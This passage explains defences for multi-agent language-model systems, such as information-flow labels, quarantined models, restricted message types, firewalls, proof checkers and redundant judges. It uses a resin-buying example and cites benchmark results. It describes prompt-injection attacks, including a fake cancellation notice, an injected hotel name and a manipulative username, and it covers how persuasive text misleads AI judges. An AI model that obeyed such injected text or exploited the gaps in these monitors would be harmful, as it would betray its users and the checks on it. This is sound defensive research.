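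A kernel that controls outgoing mail and has a list of internal addresses could reduce that 12% to zero by holding any message to an outside address until the user approved it through a separate channel that the assistant can't write to. This would work however persuasive the email was, because the kernel would never read it. But the kernel could not determine whether the user was wise to approve a message, or whether an internal message was true.

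The argument against checking meaning in a kernel therefore holds only in part. A kernel cannot guarantee that free text is true, authorised or harmless when that depends on facts it has no trustworthy record of. More computing power doesn't help if the same text could appear in a safe situation and a dangerous one. When the kernel has a trustworthy record but the text needs interpreting, the obstacle is practical, because nobody knows how to build an interpreter that is both good enough and simple enough to verify. Neither problem rules out a filter that catches most faults.

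For the resin buyer's firm, this separates fault C from fault B. The firm can stop the supplier's false approval from releasing an order by having the kernel check finance's table and ignore the email's claims about finance. It can't handle the wrong unit this way, because the right price is recorded only in the supplier's email, and something has to read it.

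## Integrity labels and restricted message formats

Even if a kernel can't determine whether the Reader's summary is true, it can track where the text came from and reject any message that doesn't fit a fixed format. Neither check requires the kernel to interpret English. Both limit what a supplier can achieve with a cleverly worded email, but they wouldn't detect a price in the wrong unit.

### Labels that follow the data

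In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba proposed a rule to protect reliable data from unreliable data. Every program and file has an integrity level. A program may read only data at or above its own level, and write only data at or below it. This reverses the Bell–La Padula rules for secrets. Under Biba's rule, a program that handles public emails can't write to anything the firm trusts more than those emails.

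A strict version of the rule would prevent the resin purchase. The Buyer spends money, so the firm gives it a high integrity level. The Analyst's recommendation depends on the Reader's summaries, which depend on suppliers' emails, so the Buyer may not read it. Biba also described a looser version, in which a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted data it has read. Under this version, the Buyer could read the recommendation but would then lose the right to place orders.

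Newer systems attach an integrity label to each piece of data. The label records how far the operator trusts the data's source, and it stays with anything derived from that data. With two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), the rule for combining them is

T ⊔ U = U.

A summary of 20 trusted documents and one untrusted email is therefore untrusted. This labeling is cautious because any word in a language model's context window might have influenced any word of its output.

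Combining data can never improve a label, so a useful system also needs endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat low-integrity data as trusted from then on. A purchasing manager could endorse an offer after reading it, or software could endorse a price after checking that it is a number in a plausible range. The system no longer protects the Buyer from endorsed data, so its guarantee depends on these decisions being sound.

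### How FIDES handles an untrusted email

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies labels to an AI agent. FIDES uses two language models, an arrangement that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One, the planner, chooses the actions. The other, the quarantined model, can read untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software around both models tracks the labels and enforces the rules.

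Suppose a user asks the agent to check the last three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES can do this in six steps:

1. The planner calls a tool that fetches the emails. The tool labels their contents as untrusted.
2. The software stores the untrusted contents in a hidden variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner's context window still contains only trusted data.
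3. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the variable contains a meeting request. The answer must be yes or no, and it goes into a second hidden variable.
4. The planner reveals this answer, which puts one yes or no from an untrusted source into its context.
5. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants. These stay hidden in a third variable.
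6. The planner calls the calendar tool and gives it the name of the third variable. The software fills in the details, compares the labels with the tool's policy, and creates the event only if the policy allows it.

The quarantined model reads the email but can't act on any instruction hidden in it. The planner takes actions without reading the email. If the planner chose to reveal the whole email, its context would become untrusted and the software would block important actions from then on.

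The policies are short rules about labels. One allows an important action only if the planner decided on it in a trusted context. Another prevents leaks by allowing a message only if all its recipients may read everything that went into it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that works through Alex's inbox. It reads an email from Priya with early sales figures, then one from Marco, who isn't authorised to see them. A reply that draws on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

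{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) environments, with 36 malicious goals. When they ran an ordinary agent on GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. FIDES reduced the number to 21 even with its policy checks off, and to zero with them on.

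The protected agents also completed fewer tasks. The table shows results for agents running on o1, a stronger reasoning model, with no attacks. The middle column is for an agent with labels and policy checks but no hidden variables.

| Environment | No protection | Labels and checks only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
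| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four environments, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 61%. With the checks off, FIDES completed 78%, so the rules caused most of the loss and the difficulty of working with hidden variables caused the rest. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer planner would presumably handle the variables better, but it still couldn't complete tasks that the rules forbid. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent.

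Costa and colleagues' count of zero excludes attacks that changed only what the agent wrote. In one, the attacker wanted the agent to tell the user that a certain place was gorgeous and worth a visit. FIDES doesn't try to stop such attacks, because they neither change the agent's actions nor leak a secret. In a chain of services, however, the next service may act on the text.

The labels in the experiment were also better informed than real ones would be. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A firm has to label its data without knowing which attacks will come, and crude labels are tempting. Microsoft has worked with GitHub, the code-hosting site, on experimental labels that treat everything in a public code repository as untrusted and everything in a private one as trusted. An employee who pastes a stranger's bug report into a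 private repository would then mark it as trusted without noticing.

### A proof about prompts

FIDES comes with proofs about its planning procedure. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a similar property for a whole programming language. They add three operations to the lambda calculus, a minimal mathematical language in which every program consists of functions. A program can send a prompt to a language model, run part of its work in a temporary copy of the conversation, or clear the conversation so that earlier text can't affect what follows. Programs can also attach labels to data and test those labels.

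Their main theorem is a form of noninterference. Write e₀ ∼ₖ e₁ if two programs, including their data, differ only in parts that an observer at level k isn't supposed to depend on. Suppose the first program finishes with conversation C₀ and result V₀, and the second with C₁ and V₁. Then

if e₀ ∼ₖ e₁, then C₀ ∼ₖ C₁ and V₀ ∼ₖ V₁.

Let k be "trusted", and let the two programs be the same agent with two different emails from a supplier. By the theorem, anything the agent produces with a trusted label is identical in both runs, so no wording of the email can change that output. The email may still be able to keep the agent from finishing, because the theorem applies only to runs that finish.

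Label tests complicate the proof because the result of a test can itself leak information. For example, with three levels (public, confidential and secret), a hidden value might be confidential in one run and secret in another. Someone who may see only public data shouldn't be able to tell the runs apart. But if the program tests whether the value is "at most confidential" and publishes the result, it will be yes in one run and no in the other. Garby and colleagues therefore prove the theorem under any one of three conditions: the program never tests labels, it uses only one label besides the default, or it tests labels only in two safe ways. A safe test either halts the program if it fails or gives its result a restrictive label of its own.

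The proof assumes that the model always gives the same response to the same conversation, but commercial models usually choose words partly at random. It also assumes that all the data is in the program from the start, so it doesn't cover an agent that fetches new data while it runs. Garby and colleagues leave both extensions to future work.

They also ran an example in which a user asked an agent to find the sender's address in the latest email and send that person a reminder about a meeting. An attacker had added a fake system notice to the email, claiming that the meeting was off and ordering the agent to send a cancellation. An ordinary agent sent the cancellation. In the protected version, the planner wrote a short program before anything had read the email. The program had a quarantined model extract the address, and the email tool refused any subject or body without a trusted label.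 The protected agent sent the reminder as the user intended, and the theorem implies that no other wording of the attacker's email could have changed the reminder's subject or body.

The recipient's address had an untrusted label, and the tool's policy allowed this because the address had to come from the email. An attacker who got the quarantined model to extract the wrong address could therefore redirect the reminder. The agent would also have sent the reminder even if the email had truthfully said that the meeting was cancelled.

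### What a trusted label leaves open

These systems stop untrusted text from choosing an action, but the text can still supply the contents of that action. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises emails and sends the summary to a colleague. One email could tell the quarantined model to write an empty summary, so the agent would perform the right action but send the colleague no information. A stricter policy could require the contents to be trusted too, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of outside emails.

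The same gap affects payments. In the FIDES benchmark, the policy for sending money checked only whether the planner had decided to pay in a trusted context, not the labels on the amount and the recipient. If a user asked the agent to pay an invoice that was forged, this policy would allow a payment to the forger's account.

Labels are most useful to the resin buyer's firm against fault C, the false approval. A policy can accept an entry in finance's own table, which has a trusted label, and reject the same words from a supplier.

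Labels do not help with fault B, because the Reader's summary comes from the supplier's email and gets an untrusted label whether the price is right or wrong. A trusted source can also be wrong. The faulty air data unit on the Qantas A330 was part of the aircraft, so a sensible designer would have labelled its readings as trusted.

### Letting only numbers and choices through

In step 3 of the calendar example, the quarantined model could answer only yes or no. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) builds a whole defence on restrictions like this. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted material, and a privileged agent acts. The quarantined agent can pass the privileged agent only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. None of these can hold a sentence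 such as "ignore your instructions". The quarantined agent can also put text into hidden variables for the user to read.

The researchers built three agents this way and compared each with an ordinary version.

- **Online shopping.** The agent buys products from a simulated store, and an attacker plants instructions in a review to steer it away from a competitor's product. In the protected version, the quarantined agent turns each review into two whole numbers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged agent gets the median of each and the number of reviews.
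- **Scheduling.** The agent arranges meetings by email, and the other party tries to make it reveal the user's whole calendar. In the protected version, only a list of suggested time slots reaches the agent that can read the calendar.
- **Fixing software bugs.** The agent reads a bug report and repairs the program, and an attacker adds an instruction to the report. In the protected version, the quarantined agent passes on only the number of the faulty file and the line numbers where it thinks the bug is.

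| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, protected | Attacks that succeeded, ordinary | Attacks that succeeded, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The attacks failed in all three cases, and the first two agents worked as well as before. The bug-fixing agent succeeded less than a third as often. It received the bug's reported location, but not what was going wrong or what the program should do instead, because the report explained that in English. Jacob and colleagues see several ways to improve on this result but leave them to later work.

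The shopping agent can still be deceived. A reviewer who falsely claims that a kettle leaks can't give the agent orders, but still lowers that review's support score. The median limits the damage as long as most reviews are honest. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception, and that a flood of negative posts about a company could mislead a share-trading agent even if every post reached it as a number.

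An attacker can also target the quarantined model itself. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a possible attack on a similar design, in which somebody registers a username like "stefan_i_am_the_right_person". When the name appears in a search for the real Stefan, it causes the quarantined model to change its answer from false to true, which is still in a valid format. Most of the weaknesses the researchers found would only make the agent fail at its task, for instance by falsely reporting that an action hadn't worked, but this one was a security risk.

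### Translating messages into a fixed vocabulary

When two companies' agents negotiate, the messages they exchange are untrusted. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) put a firewall between a user's assistant and the outside agents it deals with, so the assistant never reads the other side's words. If a hotel's agent writes "about 145 euros a night, from the 15th to the 18th of March", the assistant receives a price field and a date field.

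A language model does the translation, since people and agents can write a date in too many ways for simple software to recognise. An attacker might manipulate this model, so ordinary software then checks its output and deletes any field or value that isn't in the agreed vocabulary. Nobody can list every hotel name in advance, so the software replaces each one with a code such as "hotel_3" and restores the real name in the assistant's reply. This prevents a hotel from manipulating the assistant by calling itself "Ignore previous instructions".

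Another language model derives the vocabulary from records of honest conversations, so nobody has to write it by hand. The vocabulary had between 112 and 217 fields for each of the three subjects tested (travel, property and insurance). In one property test, an outside agent used urgency and talk of future profits to promote a home $35,000 over the user's budget. The assistant received the property type, price and number of bedrooms. It identified the price as too high and asked for alternatives.

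In travel planning with GPT-5, attempts to manipulate the assistant succeeded 55.3% of the time without protection and 1.1% of the time with the translating firewall. The plans' average rating rose from 7.7 to 8.3 with the firewall, and the share of the user's requirements they covered hardly changed. A second firewall, which makes the user's personal data less specific before the assistant receives it, mainly protects privacy.

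The loss seen with the bug-fixing agent did not occur in travel planning, probably because designers can list most of what matters about a hotel room. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect their method to work less well for open-ended tasks such as programming, where more of the content would have to be free text.

With both firewalls in place, about three-quarters of the remaining manipulation failures involved the outside agent promoting something the user hadn't asked for, mostly insurance. An unnecessary add-on is still a valid insurance product, so it fits the vocabulary, and so does a false price. The researchers concede that the firewall may make false offers harder to spot, because it removes the pushy wording that might have made the assistant suspicious.

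### How much a message can carry

Costa and colleagues rank formats by how much information they can hold, and the calculation is simple. A choice among k possible values carries at most

log₂ k bits,

where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. It is a maximum because a predictable answer tells the receiver less. If a message has several fields, their possible values multiply and their bits add up.

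| Message | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 50 suppliers | 50 | 5.6 bits |
| A price from $0.01 to $99.99 | 9,999 | 13.3 bits |
| Supplier, price, and pound or kilogram | 999,900 | 19.9 bits |
| 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10,000¹⁰⁰ | 1,329 bits |

Most strings of 100 words are nonsense, so a sensible 100-word paragraph carries less information than the maximum, but still far more than any of the other messages. An injected instruction fits easily in such a paragraph, whereas a 20-bit message has almost no room for one.

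Small messages also make the receiver easier to test. If the Buyer can receive only a yes or a no, its developers can try both and observe what it does. They could even run a simple program on all 999,900 combinations of supplier, price and unit, but they couldn't test every possible paragraph.

These limits hold only if the designers also restrict the number of messages and the size of the numbers. A service that sends 1,329 yes-or-no answers can pass on as much information as the paragraph. So can a single 400-digit whole number, because 10,000¹⁰⁰ equals 10⁴⁰⁰. The method of Jacob and colleagues sets no upper limit on whole numbers. Two services with a private code might decode such a number into English, though an honest Buyer wouldn't. Researchers have also passed traits from one model to another by training the second on lists of numbers from the first. A firm that worries about such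 cases should give every number a range.

### One wrong bit

Fault C can occur with a single bit of information. Suppose the firm gives the Buyer a form with a field called "approved", which can be yes or no. A quarantined model reads the supplier's email to fill in the form. The email says that finance has approved the order, so the model answers yes. The Buyer places the order based on this answer, which is a valid value and contains no instructions.

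FIDES has an optional rule that could make this mistake easier. It lets a policy accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text as a basis for important actions, because the text's influence is then limited to one bit. The benchmark tests did not include this rule. Accepting such an answer seems reasonable for a question like "does this email ask for a meeting?", where a false yes produces an unwanted calendar entry, but it would be reckless for "has finance approved this order?" The two answers have the same format and capacity, so the firm has to decide for each question whether to accept an answer from outsiders.

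Fault B is also a single wrong bit if the form asks the Reader to choose between "per pound" and "per kilogram". The form helps a little because the Reader can no longer leave out the unit, and ordinary software can do the conversion. But a Reader that misreads "lb" will tick the wrong box, and the price will be wrong by a factor of 2.2.

### When nuance can't cross

A form also loses true information. If finance writes "approved subject to final quote", neither yes nor no is right. The designers could add "conditional" as a third value, which raises the capacity to 1.6 bits, but the Buyer would still not know the condition.

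A form for price offers has no field for the stranger's warning about resin that failed its fire test, so the software would delete the warning and the purchase would go ahead. The firm could add a yes-or-no field for "raises a safety concern" and have a person read the original email whenever the answer is yes.

A form can draw more information from a sender than free text would. If the form requires the thickness of the pieces used in a flame test, the supplier with the misleading test result has to give it, lie about it or leave a visible gap. This works only for questions the designers thought to ask.

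### How much human approval labels save

Many AI agents ask a person to approve every important action, which protects the user only as long as that person reads the requests carefully. An agent that uses labels has to ask only when an action would break a policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) measures how many requests this avoids. It also presents PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. The table shows results for o3-mini on the AgentDojo tasks.

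| Agent | Approval requests in completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every important action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and checks only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 requests and FIDES 36.8, although FIDES completed slightly more tasks. In a separate test on simulated websites, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The tasks were to upvote or comment on a post, so the agent never had to base a decision on what a stranger had written. The resin purchase is harder because the choice of supplier depends on the suppliers' emails.

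No people took part in these experiments. The researchers counted the requests and assumed that a person would have approved each one that led to a completed task. The figures therefore show how much work labels save, but not whether people make better decisions when they get fewer requests.

PRUDENTIA asks users fewer questions partly because it asks for endorsement instead of approval. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten jobs. A user who endorses the email answers one question, and the agent then does all ten jobs, which would otherwise need ten separate approvals. But the user endorses the email before seeing what the agent will do with it, and may miss text that the sender has hidden, as in the false $88,000 invoices. The endorsement would cover the hidden text too, whereas a request to approve the payment would at least show the amount.

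Kolluri and colleagues also caution that labels can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks, because a model may still misunderstand its task or make something up. A Buyer that complies with every label policy would order resin at $4.00 per kilogram without asking, whereas a manager who had to approve every order might notice that the price is suspiciously low.

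## Checking messages at the receiving service

A manager who thinks $4.00 per kilogram looks too cheap is comparing the Reader's message with outside information, such as last year's prices. The Analyst cannot make this comparison because it has only the summary. The Reader cannot serve as the detector because, under Kopetz's rule, a detector must be outside the component it checks. Confining a wrong value therefore requires a second judge with its own access to the facts. The firm has to decide where to put this judge and what evidence to give it.

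### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) gave network designers a reason to put such checks at the edges of a system. They argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that some functions can be complete and correct "only with the knowledge and help of the application" at each end of the communication. The network itself can provide at most a partial version, which may still save time.

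Saltzer and colleagues' main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. A disk may return wrong data, a program may make a mistake in copying, the processor or memory may briefly malfunction, the network may lose or alter part of the file, and either computer may crash. A perfect network would prevent only one of these five failures. They have B read the finished copy back from its own disk, calculate a checksum and send it to A. Comparing this with the checksum of the original checks every step in between, and if the two don't match, A sends the file again.

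Programmers at MIT had relied on their network instead. The network verified a checksum each time data travelled from one gateway computer to the next, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One gateway began to swap two bytes about once in every million bytes it passed on. The swaps damaged the source files of an operating system, and the files' owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

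A partitioning kernel has the same limitation as those checksums, because fault B happens inside the Reader. The ends of the resin purchase are the supplier's offer and the firm's payment. Suppose the firm wants 10,000 kilograms and expects to pay $40,000, but the supplier charges $4.00 per pound and expects about $88,185. If the Buyer has to get the supplier's total before it pays, the two totals will differ, whichever service made the mistake. The firm should ask for the supplier's total without revealing its own, because a supplier that stood to gain from a mistake could otherwise agree to the firm's figure.

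Checks on each step can miss a failure of the whole process. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge gave the pumps correct commands, but a fault kept it from sending them. A backup system should have produced a low-fuel warning, but the display system ignored such warnings unless both main computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby would have a monitor check the fuel in the tanks, which is what matters for safety, and not just whether each computer meets its own specification. For the resin buyer, the equivalent is to check the price the firm actually pays per kilogram.

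Earlier checks still save work. If a network loses one message in 100, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 almost never does. If the only check came at the end, the sender would have to resend the larger file many times. Similarly, the firm would rather catch a wrong unit before the Analyst has rejected the cheaper supplier.

### From plausible numbers to proofs

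A range check requires the least understanding of a message. Suppose the firm's software rejects any resin price outside $5 to $10 per kilogram. It would reject the Reader's $4.00. If an offer's true price is within this range, the check would also catch the Reader reporting its price per pound as a price per kilogram, because even $10 per kilogram is only about $4.54 per pound. But it would miss the same mistake in an offer of $6.00 per pound. The true price is $13.23 per kilogram, which is outside the range, but the reported "$6.00 per kilogram" would pass.

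A range check can also reject correct values. In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled several times and rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. Its monitoring system classed such readings as impossible, treated them as a sign that a data line had failed, and reset the line. According to Littlewood and Rushby, this blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to regain control. The monitor had worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of a failed line. The firm can safely use a narrow range if an unusual price only prompts a phone call, but not if it cancels an urgent order.

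Plausibility checks can cover many results at once. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a language model graded a small model's answers to trivia questions. The first run produced 190 verdicts of "correct" and none of "incorrect", although the researchers had read wrong answers themselves. This happened because their software searched each verdict for the word "correct", which also appears in "incorrect". The resin buyer's firm might notice that every supplier that quotes in pounds suddenly costs half as much.

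The receiving service can also compare the price with a second source, such as the supplier's price list or another service that reads the email separately. Either could catch the $6.00 mistake that passed the range check, because the comparison doesn't depend on guessing which prices are plausible. The service has to make the comparison every time, though. The Qantas A330 had a third air data unit with correct readings, but its computers accepted the false spike without checking it against that unit.

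An executable test runs a program to check a claim. The firm could require the Reader to copy the price exactly as the supplier wrote it, such as "$4.00/lb". Ordinary software would confirm that this text appears in the email, convert the price to $8.82 per kilogram, and check it against any total the supplier gave. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) applies this idea to scientific answers by letting a language model run code that checks units and compares numbers within a tolerance. The firm's program would catch fault B, but it wouldn't show whether "$4.00/lb" was the current price or last year's.

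Tests cover only the cases that testers try. Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can support a claimed failure rate as low as about one in 10,000, if each kind of case appears as often in the tests as it would in real use and the testers can reliably tell whether an answer is right.

The firm's developers could formally prove that their software converts every price correctly and never compares a price per pound with a price per kilogram. But the proof would not show that the supplier wrote the values the software receives, such as "4.00" and "lb". If the supplier wrote "lb" and the Reader supplied "kg", the software would treat the price per pound as a price per kilogram.

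### Accepting a proof from an unreliable author

Proofs offer much stronger protection when the message is a mathematical claim. A proof checker is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finding the proof may take an enormous search, but the checker doesn't have to repeat it. The result is the same whether the proof comes from an expert, an error-prone language model or a fraud.

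The part of a proof checker that must be trusted can be very small. Littlewood and Rushby report that the core of one checker, HOL Light, has about 400 lines of code, and that its developers proved the core sound using a stronger version of the same system. The programs that search for proofs can be larger and don't need to be trusted, as long as the core checks their results.

When a message contains a proof, a sound checker guarantees that the message has no harmful influence. If the specification is "accept only theorems that follow from these axioms", no wording can get the checker to accept a theorem that doesn't follow, and valid proofs still pass. This works because the verdict depends only on the proof and the rules of logic, whereas the truth of "finance has approved the order" depends on facts outside the message.

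OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 shows what this makes possible. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula built from three-variable clauses. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm needs at least

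2^(cn)

steps for formulas with n variables. An AI system found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. OpenAI published the argument with a proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Fortnow hadn't verified it himself, but two days after the announcement he considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. By then, other researchers had also posted simpler proofs.

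Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the meaning by hand and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, although with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's.

Szeider also calculated that the paper's best algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger one. So although the theorem is true, someone who heard that AI had found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT would be wrong to expect faster software.

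Littlewood and Rushby consider an incorrect formal specification the main danger in this kind of work. Researchers used software to analyse specifications, including some from industry, and found flaws in most of them. The best remedy is to try to prove statements that should follow from the specification, and to confirm that statements that shouldn't follow have a counterexample. For example, the resin buyer's developers could check that their specification ranks $4.00 per pound as more expensive than $6.00 per kilogram.

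Formal proofs can also take a lot of work. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of a short proof with a step so obvious that he had left it out of an earlier account: a program combining a few simple, fast operations is itself fast. This step is very complicated to formalise. AI is reducing the work, although people still have to read the statement being proved. Before Fortnow published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result he had used to illustrate the difficulty.

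### Two channels, one of them simple

A checker can be far more valuable than its test results suggest if it is simple enough to have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby's theory of such checkers grew out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody expected it to be faultless, and its target was at most one failure per 1,000 occasions when the reactor has to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers could plausibly claim that it had no design faults.

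Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let pB be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. A perfect B never fails, so both channels can fail together only if B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

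P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB.

The probability that A fails on a particular demand can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect, because B's imperfection is a fact about its whole design and gives no information about whether A will fail on that demand. Multiplying the failure rates of two fallible channels would be a mistake, because a demand that makes one fail is often hard for the other too.

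Suppose the Reader gets the price wrong in one offer out of 100. Before any payment, a short program compares the firm's total with the supplier's and blocks the payment if they differ. After proving and testing the program, engineers think there is one chance in 1,000 that it contains any flaw. The probability of paying a wrong price is then at most

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000 offers. Without the program, it would be 1,000 in 100,000.

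The engineers may also have misunderstood something that affects both channels, such as whether the totals include tax. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a further probability, C, that both are certain to fail:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

In the paper's example, pA and pB are both one in 1,000 and C is one in 100,000, a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common-cause faults. The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, and C accounts for roughly ten-elevenths of it, so a better program would hardly reduce the total.

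Now suppose the firm replaces the short program with a language model that reads the email and the summary. The model will certainly misjudge some offers, so pB is 1 and the bound becomes

0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

The bound is still true, but the firm could have claimed it with no checker at all, because it treats an imperfect checker as worthless. The model might catch nine out of ten of the Reader's mistakes, but the firm could learn this only by measuring how often the two fail together, and the result might not hold for new kinds of email. Similarly, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping machine learning out of the guards in a monitoring system because it may make their behaviour impossible to verify.

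### How well language models judge

Firms use language models as judges because simple programs can't read most emails. These judges do well on clear cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), they correctly classified answers as accurate or not about 96% of the time. On the ambiguous answers, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 70.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 57.1%. The most detailed prompt raised the judges' accuracy on ambiguous answers from 61.8% to 66.3%, but lowered it on a clearer group from 98.1% to 93.6%.

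A well-written argument can make a judge accept a wrong answer. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, and all 14 judges tested often gave them higher scores. GPT-4o, the most robust, still raised its scores by up to 4.2%.

An argument can mislead a judge even if it wasn't written to persuade. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. Each judge saw the same answers with and without a plain explanation of why the answer was supposedly right. The table shows how often some of the judges rejected wrong and correct answers.

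| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, no explanation | Wrong answers rejected, with explanation | Correct answers rejected, no explanation | Correct answers rejected, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 22.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6% | 17.7% | 20.7% | 4.8% |
| Average of all 14 | 42.4% | 29.7% | 23.3% | 12.6% |

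On average, explanations made the judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a firm that tracked only accuracy would miss most of the change. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques had about the same effect as plain explanations. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, and judging images is harder than reading a price. Still, the firm would be wise to send a judge the Reader's figure without the Reader's reasons.

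Access to the original source matters more. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a task close to fault B, deciding whether one value in a tool call is right. In 257 cases, the researchers put the correct value in a list with seven wrong ones. The judge saw only the first 1,000 characters of the list, as it might in a real system that shortens long documents. When the correct value was in this part, four judges scored between 0.92 and nearly 1 on AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. When the value was further down, they scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The judges tended to prefer a wrong value they could see to a right one they couldn't. Three of them were also given the full text, and their scores rose to at least 0.98.

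More text can also mislead the judges. Ma and colleagues showed four judges 59 wrong values, along with every passage in which each value appeared. Three of the judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of the values, while the largest model accepted only two. When correct values did not appear anywhere in the history, even the full history did not help any of the three judges that received it, and it made two of them worse.

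This can make fault B harder to catch. The supplier's email contains the number 4.00 but not 8.82, so a judge that compares the Reader's "$4.00 per kilogram" with the email will find a matching number and may accept it.

Ma and colleagues address this by having a separate model read the full history, without seeing the proposed value, and write a note for the judge stating what the value should be and where it comes from. With this note, all four judges scored at least 0.98 in the test with hidden values. The firm could similarly have a second model read the email without the Reader's summary and return only a number and a unit. Ordinary software would then convert both prices and compare them, so no language model would have to judge whether they match.

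This arrangement catches fault B unless both models misread "lb" in the same way. Having more models read the message would help, but not in proportion to their number. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten language-model judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

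## Errors that services share from the start

Ten judges offer little extra protection if they have all learned the same mistake. In fault D, the Reader, the Analyst and the Buyer share a false belief about the fire-safety standard for plugs. For example, a new edition of the standard might require a flame test at the thickness of the finished plug, whereas the old edition accepted thicker test pieces. The services share a model, and most of its training text describes the old edition. The Reader leaves the test thickness out of its summary because it seems irrelevant, the Analyst recommends the resin, and the Buyer finds the certificate in order.

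No boundary between the services can stop this error, because each service already has it. Labels don't help, because the error is in the model's weights, which the firm treats as trusted. Fixed formats don't help either, since a false "yes" fits any format that records whether the certificate is valid.

### Shared causes and spreading errors

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao et al., 2022) attributes common-cause failures to a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which is whatever lets that cause affect several components. In fault D, the shared cause is the outdated text, and the coupling mechanism is the model that all three services run on.

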